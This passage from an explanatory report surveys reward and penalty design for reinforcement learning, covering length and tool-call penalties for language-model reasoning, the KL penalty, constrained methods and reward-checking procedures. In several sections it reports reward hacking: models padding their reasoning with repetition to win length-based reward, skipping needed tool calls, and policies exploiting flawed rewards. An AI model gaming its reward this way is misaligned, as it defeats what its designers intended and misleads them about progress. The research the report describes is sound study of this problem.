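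Training can also break down altogether. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes accuracy collapsing as answers get shorter, often early in training. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports that explicit length penalties led to cut-off, incorrect answers in its experiments. The paper proposes an alternative method, in which several problems share limited space in one answer, so its comparison may understate how well length penalties can work.

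### Padding and repetition

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that when they rewarded only correct answers, their models' reasoning grew until it exceeded the length limit, and accuracy fell. They therefore designed a reward that varies with length along a cosine curve. A correct answer earns more if it is short, while a wrong answer loses less if it is long, which encourages the model to keep trying when it is unlikely to be right.

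Suppose the limit is 16,000 tokens and the reward for a wrong answer rises along the curve from −1 at length zero to 0 near the limit. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens receives −0.85 and one of 12,000 tokens −0.15, so the model can gain 0.7 points by adding 8,000 tokens of any kind to the shorter answer.

The reward made training more stable and improved test results. But with enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues treat as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches.

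A penalty for repeated sequences of words reduced the problem. It worked better as a per-step penalty on the repeated tokens than as a single deduction at the end of the answer, probably because the per-step penalty identified the tokens that caused the problem.

They also found that giving longer correct answers a higher reward made length grow explosively. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that models exploit rewards meant to encourage longer reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* reports that outputs grew longer and repeated in cycles after length rewards were applied directly.

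### Newer designs and deployed models

Papers from 2026 mostly refine these formulas. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* and *Think Dense, Not Long* compare lengths only among correct answers, so that a wrong answer isn't rewarded for being short. *Think Dense, Not Long* also varies the penalty with the problem's difficulty, as do several methods in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* sets the penalty for each part of the reasoning according to that part's role.

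Developers report training some released models with similar penalties, but outsiders usually can't check how much each part of the training contributed.

| Developer's report | Length penalty |
| --- | --- |
| *Kimi k1.5* (2025) | Position within the group, added after an initial period without it |
| *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) | L1's exact target for about 300 training steps, then its maximum target for about 100 |
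| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) | A length reward for correct answers only, with a separate penalty for repetition |
| *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) | A charge near the limit, weaker for correct answers to hard questions |

HyperCLOVA's target length ranges from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and the maximum is four times the longest target in L1. The BlueLM report claims a significant reduction in average length. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, an answer cut off at the limit always receives the full penalty, so the model can't benefit from using its whole budget without finishing.

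*DAPO* stated in 2025 that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 left out key training details. The published formulas may therefore differ from those the largest developers use.

### Costs for tool calls

A tool call resembles firing the lander's engine more closely than a token does. The model chooses whether to make one, each call costs time or money, and answering without one carries no such cost. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced a method called OTC, for "optimal tool calls". The simpler of its two versions gives an answer with m tool calls the score

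cos(πm/(2m + c))

where c is the maximum number of calls. With c = 4, the score is 1 for no calls, 0.87 for one, 0.71 for two, 0.59 for three and 0.5 for four. The method multiplies this score by the reward for correctness, so a wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it makes.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards, and found that the model could then increase its reward by making fewer calls, even when its answer was wrong. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly without searching and a 60% chance with four searches.

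| | No searches | Four searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward if added | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Expected reward if multiplied | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Multiplying doesn't remove the incentive to skip useful calls. If the chance of a correct answer without searching were 40%, skipping all four calls would give an expected reward of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for searching. Four calls are worthwhile only if they more than double that chance.

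The second version compares m with n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question. If n is at least 1, the score is sin(πm/(m + n)), which equals 1 when m = n. For a question that needs two calls, an attempt with four scores 0.87. This is more lenient than the first version, which gives 0.5 for four calls on any question.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with the same models trained only for correctness. In the search tests the models answered factual questions, and in the code tests they wrote programs to help solve AIME problems. The search results in the table use the first version and the code results use the second.

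| Test | Model size | Calls per question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, Natural Questions | 3 billion | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| Search, Natural Questions | 7 billion | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 7 billion | 3.74 → 1.46 | 38.0% → 38.3% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 1.5 billion | 2.2 → 1.1 | 23.3% → 20.0% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 7 billion | 2.1 → 0.7 | 36.7% → 36.7% |
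| Code, AIME 2025 | 7 billion | 2.1 → 0.8 | 26.7% → 23.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy in the search tests with fewer than half the calls, so most of the calls it stopped making were unnecessary. But Wang and colleagues also changed the instructions for the search tests, telling the model to call tools only when needed, which may explain some of the reduction. They left the instructions unchanged for the code tests, where each drop of 3.3 percentage points is a single question.

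It is harder to tell whether the models skipped calls they needed. On HotpotQA, the larger model trained with the second version missed 12% of questions that a baseline model answered correctly, and answered 8% that the baseline missed. Missing searches may have caused some of those errors, but the percentages don't show the cause. On 2Wiki, a test that requires combining several facts, calls fell from 2.5 to 0.9 per question and accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%. On Bamboogle, another such test, calls fell from 1.9 to 0.8 per question and accuracy rose from 20.3% to 25.0%.

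*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can make a model explore its tools less and learn to avoid them altogether, much as the corridor robot learned to wait. *CARE-PO* (2026) cites reports of search agents whose training collapsed and of policies that cut tool calls indiscriminately.

*CARE-PO* also points out that OTC's standard of efficiency comes from the model's own attempts and drifts as the model changes. For example, a lucky guess could set n to 0 for a question that normally needs a search. A correct answer with one search would then score 0.87 instead of 1.

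*AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts the tool penalty to difficulty, reports 44.4% fewer calls on AIME 2024 than its baseline and 6.6 percentage points higher accuracy. It also claims a clear advantage over OTC, but it allowed its models only one call per question, while OTC's models could make three. The 14.2% accuracy loss it attributes to OTC is a relative figure for a fall from 23.3% to 20.0%, or one question.

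Penalties on tokens and tool calls may also work against each other. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned longer before acting made fewer tool calls, and more than 70% of those calls succeeded. Agents that reasoned briefly called tools often, and their calls failed more. If longer reasoning caused the difference, a heavy token penalty could shorten the reasoning but increase the number of tool calls.

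### The KL penalty

Another penalty applies to each token according to how far training has changed the model's preference for it. Training compares the current policy π with a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, and maximises

expected reward − β·KL(π, π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a whole answer, it is the average, over answers the current model writes, of

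log(π(token)/π_ref(token)), added up over all tokens

If the reference model gives two words equal probability and the trained model gives the first 80%, the divergence at that token is 0.8·log(1.6) + 0.2·log(0.4), or about 0.19. With β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.00019 points. If the same shift occurs at each of 10,000 tokens and the penalties are summed, the total is 1.9 points, more than a 1-point reward for a correct answer. GRPO's original formula divides by the answer's length, so its penalty doesn't grow this way.

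The weight β determines how far training for reward moves the model from the reference model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the outcome for a reference model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| β | Correct answers under the best policy | Divergence from the reference |
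| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

With a heavy penalty, the model misses most of the available reward. Reducing β from 0.2 to 0.1 gains little more reward in this example, but if the reward were flawed, the smaller penalty would let the model exploit the flaw further.

Papers from 2025 differ on whether to keep the penalty. Arora and Zanette kept it with a weight of 0.001, and Wang and colleagues included it in their objective for tool use. *DAPO* dropped it, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, followed *DAPO*, and *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the same reason for dropping it. *DAPO* has no separate result for removing the penalty, so it doesn't show how much the removal helped.

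*DAPO* also checks answers with a fixed rule. The argument for dropping the penalty is weaker when another model predicts how much people will like an answer, because training can push the policy towards text that that model overrates.

Kimi Team and colleagues kept a penalty on drift but measured it from the model's previous iteration. This limits how far the model moves in each iteration without tying it to its starting point. If each iteration reached its best policy, a penalty weight of 1 would take the model in the table from 10% correct to 23%, 45%, 69% and then 86% over four iterations.

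## Ways to set a penalty and check it

A designer has to choose a number for every penalty described so far, such as the lander's 0.3 points per frame or the β of the KL penalty. People often don't know the right number, but they can say how much fuel a flight may use or which of two flights is better. Several methods start from that kind of knowledge instead of a hand-picked number.

### A budget instead of a price

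Constrained reinforcement learning limits a cost instead of weighting it in the reward. The agent maximises its expected return R while keeping its expected cost C at or below a limit d. For the lander, C could be the number of frames in which the main engine fires, with d = 100, roughly what the built-in pilot uses. R would then leave out the usual main-engine penalty.

The standard method turns the limit back into a penalty, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

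R − λ(C − d)

The agent maximises this for the current value of λ (lambda), and training adjusts λ at intervals:

new λ = old λ + η(C − d), or 0 if the result is negative

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. The λd term is the same for every policy, so at any moment the agent faces an ordinary action penalty of λ points per frame. Unlike a fixed penalty, λ rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls while the agent stays below it.

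Suppose λ starts at the standard 0.3 and η is 0.002. With invented frame counts, training might go like this:

| Round | Average main-engine frames | C − d | New λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | +50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 130 | +30 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 110 | +10 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 90 | −10 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 96 | −4 | 0.45 |

The limit applies to the average flight, so an agent can meet it by letting some flights fall freely. For example, an agent that needs to fire for 120 frames to land could meet the budget by landing five flights in six and letting the sixth fall. Without engine penalties, a landing returns 261 points and a free fall −142, so for this agent falling becomes as good as landing once λ reaches about 3.4 points per frame. If the agent never learns to land on less fuel, the update will raise λ to that level. A budget below 60 frames would have the same effect on even the most skilful agent,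 because every safe landing takes at least 60.

A constraint also gives the agent no reason to save fuel below the limit. If the best policy without a fuel penalty already uses 90 frames, λ falls to 0 and stays there. A constraint suits a tank that holds 100 frames' worth of fuel, but a fixed penalty per frame is a better model of fuel bought by the litre.

The update tends to oscillate. Because λ accumulates past excesses, it keeps rising until fuel use reaches the limit, and by then it may be too high. Fuel use then drops well below the limit, λ falls for too long, and the cycle repeats. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that these swings cause agents to break their limits during training. The paper reduces the swings with PID control, an engineering method that responds to the current excess and how fast it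 is changing, as well as to past excesses. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller for the same purpose.

The designer still has to choose η and the starting value of λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for a library of safe-learning algorithms, warns that high values can lead to low reward and low values can lead to broken limits.

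### Fixed and adaptive weights compared

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight simulated tasks to compare a fixed penalty weight, λ, with one updated during training. In four tasks the agent moved around hazards, and in the other four it ran as fast as it could under a speed limit. They trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ, ten runs per value, and picked the best one for each of two cost limits per task. They then compared these weights with the simple update and a PID update.

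The table counts results over the 16 combinations of task and limit, based on the average of ten runs.

| | Best fixed weight | Simple update | PID update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost within the limit | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Highest return of the methods within the limit | 2 | 7 | 6 |

In the remaining combination, all three methods broke the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, and the counts support this conclusion. Some violations were tiny, such as an average cost of 25.5 against a limit of 25, and individual runs varied widely. The PID update ran with its response to the rate of change switched off, so the experiment provides little evidence about damping.

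The fixed weights did not always bring the average cost close to the limit. In one task, the limit was 25 but the chosen weight gave an average cost of only 4.75. Spoor and colleagues had read the weights off smoothed curves, which may explain some of these misses. Finding the weights took 250 training runs per task, whereas an adaptive method adjusts the weight within a single run.

A weight that works on one task may be far too large on another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest that kept at least three quarters of the unpenalised return was 1 in a simple grid task, 10 in two other tasks and 30 in the remaining two. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), an agent with adaptive weights broke its temperature limits less than agents with any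 of the fixed weights tested.

Adaptive weights therefore seem worth using when the limit reflects a real requirement. Spoor and colleagues note that designers often set it arbitrarily. In one of their navigation tasks, lowering the limit below about 20 sharply reduced the return, while raising it above 20 gained little. A designer who picks 10 out of caution may lose much of the task reward without knowing it.

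### Choosing after seeing the options

Another approach is to keep the objectives separate, train policies that trade them off differently, and choose between the policies after seeing their results. MO-Gymnasium's lander supports this by returning four numbers at each step instead of one. Two of them are for fuel, and each ranges from −1 to 0, so they appear to measure raw engine use, without the standard weights of 0.3 and 0.03.

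Suppose training with several weightings produces these four policies:

| Policy | Landings per 100 flights | Main-engine frames per flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99 | 130 |
| B | 98 | 100 |
| C | 94 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 85 |

D is never the best choice, because C lands more often on less fuel. The other three form a Pareto frontier, meaning that switching from one to another improves one measure only by worsening the other. Moving from A to B saves 3,000 frames over 100 flights and adds one crash. Moving from B to C saves another 2,000 frames but adds four crashes, a saving of only 500 frames per additional crash.

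Under the standard reward, the difference between a landing and a crash is worth 667 frames of fuel, so B is best. If the craft is worth 5,000 frames of fuel, A is best. Most people would find it easier to pick from this table than to decide in advance to deduct 0.3 points per frame.

The drawback is that this takes a lot of training. Spoor and colleagues plotted frontiers of this kind for their eight tasks, and their whole study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 hours of processor-core time. Plotting a frontier is practical for a simulated lander but usually not for a real robot.

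### Tuning by search

A computer can also search for weights, but it needs a measure of success other than the reward it is changing. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* used landing time as this measure for the lander. The search varied the reward weights, the learning settings (such as the discount factor and learning rate), or both. The table gives the median landing time, where lower is better.

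| What the search could change | PPO | SAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 273 | 208 |
| Reward weights | 287 | 175 |
| Learning settings | 265 | 194 |
| Both | 234 | 177 |

Searching over both never did much worse than the better of the two separate searches, and it helped most on harder tasks, such as a simulated humanoid. On the lander, the range of distance weights that led to successful training depended strongly on the learning settings, so a weight that fails with one discount factor may work with another.

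The search left the engine penalties at their standard values but made them much larger relative to the other reward terms. In the best PPO result, the distance weight fell from 100 to about 3 and the speed weight from 100 to about 1. This made the engine penalty about 32 times as large relative to the distance term and 100 times as large relative to the speed term. A frame of braking that used to earn 4.7 points through the speed term now earned about 0.05, less than its 0.3-point penalty.

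The agent still landed quickly, and its flights scored a median of 286 under the standard reward. The rewards for landing and crashing hadn't changed, so a crash still lost as many points as 667 frames of firing the engine. This suggests that the engine penalty's size relative to the terminal rewards matters more than its size relative to the shaping terms, at least once an agent can find the landing reward. However, this is a single result, and the search selected it because it worked.

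A separate measure of success can also expose a faulty reward. In a task where a robot arm wipes a table, the search found policies that cleaned better but scored lower under the task's standard reward. That reward gives the arm points for each step it touches the table, so an arm that keeps wiping until time runs out can score higher than one that finishes early.

### Tuning by hand

Most designers tune by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and wrote to their designers. All eight groups that described their process had adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably.

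A reward tuned this way can overfit, working under the test conditions but failing elsewhere. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, and the extra training may let it find a loophole that the others missed. The reward may also depend on the quirks of one algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) names overfitting as one cause of bad rewards and reports that experts struggled to tune as few as four weights in a small grid task.

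*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested a tool that might help. The coefficient compares how a reward function and a human expert rank pairs of episodes. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked differently) / all pairs

It runs from −1 to 1. For example, agreement on 13 pairs out of 15 gives 11/15, or 0.73.

Eleven practitioners watched 15 pairs of lander flights, saw an expert's preference for each pair, and set eight reward weights to match those preferences. All of them could see the return that their weights gave each flight, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained with those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of flights on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a lower workload.

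The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The whole 20% came from one person, whose reward led to landings in 99% of flights, while the other four in that group got none. A high coefficient didn't guarantee success. A reward with a coefficient of 0.73 led to landings in 17% of flights, while one with a coefficient of 0.62 led to landings in all of them, as did the lander's standard reward.

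Five participants penalised the agent for burning fuel in the main engine, four gave this no weight and two rewarded it. For the five who penalised it, the table shows how many frames of firing the main engine would lose the agent as many points as crashing instead of landing.

| Reward | Frames equal to a crash | Landings on the pad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the coefficient | 200 | 0% |
| Without the coefficient | 1,020 | 0% |
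| Without the coefficient | 2,000 | 99% |
| With the coefficient | 2,060 | 100% |
| With the coefficient | 20,100 | 60% |
| Standard reward | 667 | 100% |

There is no clear pattern, and the other weights varied just as much. The study also measured only whether the craft reached the pad, so its results can't show which rewards saved fuel.

People adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, with or without the coefficient. The researchers therefore also had a computer choose weights to match 148 of the expert's preferences. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 70% of flights, about as often as agents trained with rewards from people who had the coefficient.

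### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over the trial and error. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives a language model a description of the task and asks it to write reward functions as code. Eureka trains an agent with each function, keeps the one that worked best, and gives the model statistics on that function's terms so that the model can revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of this on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The eight reward functions led to success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

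The paper compares six such systems under equal conditions and finds that most perform about equally well. It also tests 30 design choices. Only four clearly helped, and they were simple ones, such as summarising the feedback and keeping the best version of an agent from each training run. Later rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the model was mostly adjusting the weights of terms it had already written, as human designers do.

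High scores didn't always mean good behaviour. On a set of tasks with a simulated humanoid, nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors of the paper. But simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well as those policies, so the benchmark's reward was at least partly at fault. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

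Systems that use a language model to write reward functions need a measure of success to choose between them. If that measure ignores fuel, the model can write any per-step fuel penalty, or none, without affecting which reward is chosen.

### Checks before training

Some mistakes can be found in the reward function before any agent trains on it. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, one of which is to compare the returns of two episodes when it is obvious which episode is better. They calculated the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven gave the car that crashed a higher return.

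Another check is to find the break-even risk, at which trying and idling are equally good. Suppose a parked car scores 0, a successful trip scores 100 and a crash scores −900. Driving is then better than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. Lowering that limit to one trip in a million would take a crash penalty of about 100 million. For all nine reward functions, the break-even crash rate was higher than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

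The same checks work for the lander:

1. List episodes the agent might produce, including a good one, a wasteful one, a failure and one in which it puts off the task.
2. Rank them by how desirable they are, before calculating anything.
3. Calculate each return, without discounting and with the discount factor planned for training.
4. Look for pairs in the wrong order.
5. Find the chance of a crash at which landing and hovering are equally good, and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

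The table gives the undiscounted returns, with no random push at the start.

| Episode | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Soft landing on the pad, 100 main-engine frames | 231 |
| Soft landing on the pad, 200 frames | 201 |
| Soft landing 3 units from the pad's centre, 100 frames | 201 |
| Hard crash on the pad, 100 frames | −36 |
| Hovering 1 unit above the pad until the time limit | −46 |
| Free fall | −142 |
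| Hovering at the starting height until the time limit | −172 |

A landing outside the flags scores the same as a landing on the pad that uses twice the fuel. A designer who cares about the pad may want to change this. The hard crash also scores higher than either kind of hovering, much like the driving rewards that favoured a crash over a parked car. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose. The owner of a real craft would rather have it intact in the air, but when a crash was inevitable, the expert in the lander study preferred crashing quickly to hovering first, because it saved fuel.

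Discounting changes the order of the behaviours. At γ = 0.99, hovering at the starting height loses only 17 points, while the free fall loses about 90, so the third step compares returns with and without discounting. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out because it is usually a training aid and not part of the task, but the agent learns from the discounted rewards.

For the fifth step, the earlier calculation at γ = 0.99 showed that attempting a landing is better than hovering unless the chance of a crash exceeds about 59%. Lowering that threshold to 10% would require raising the crash penalty from 100 to about 1,070. A penalty that large could teach a beginner to hover and never practise landing. Knox and colleagues discuss the same problem with cars that learn not to move. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty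 and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

These checks can only test episodes that somebody thought of. A designer could have compared a finished boat race with a crash without imagining a lagoon full of reappearing targets. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in such a complex setting, and suggests software that automatically generates dangerous traffic situations.

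Designers can also test the trained agent on criteria outside its reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) did this in a study where 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simulated car, counting seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. For the lander, similar tests could count frames with the main engine firing, seconds spent hovering and landings outside the flags. These counts would show a change in behaviour even if the return stayed the same.
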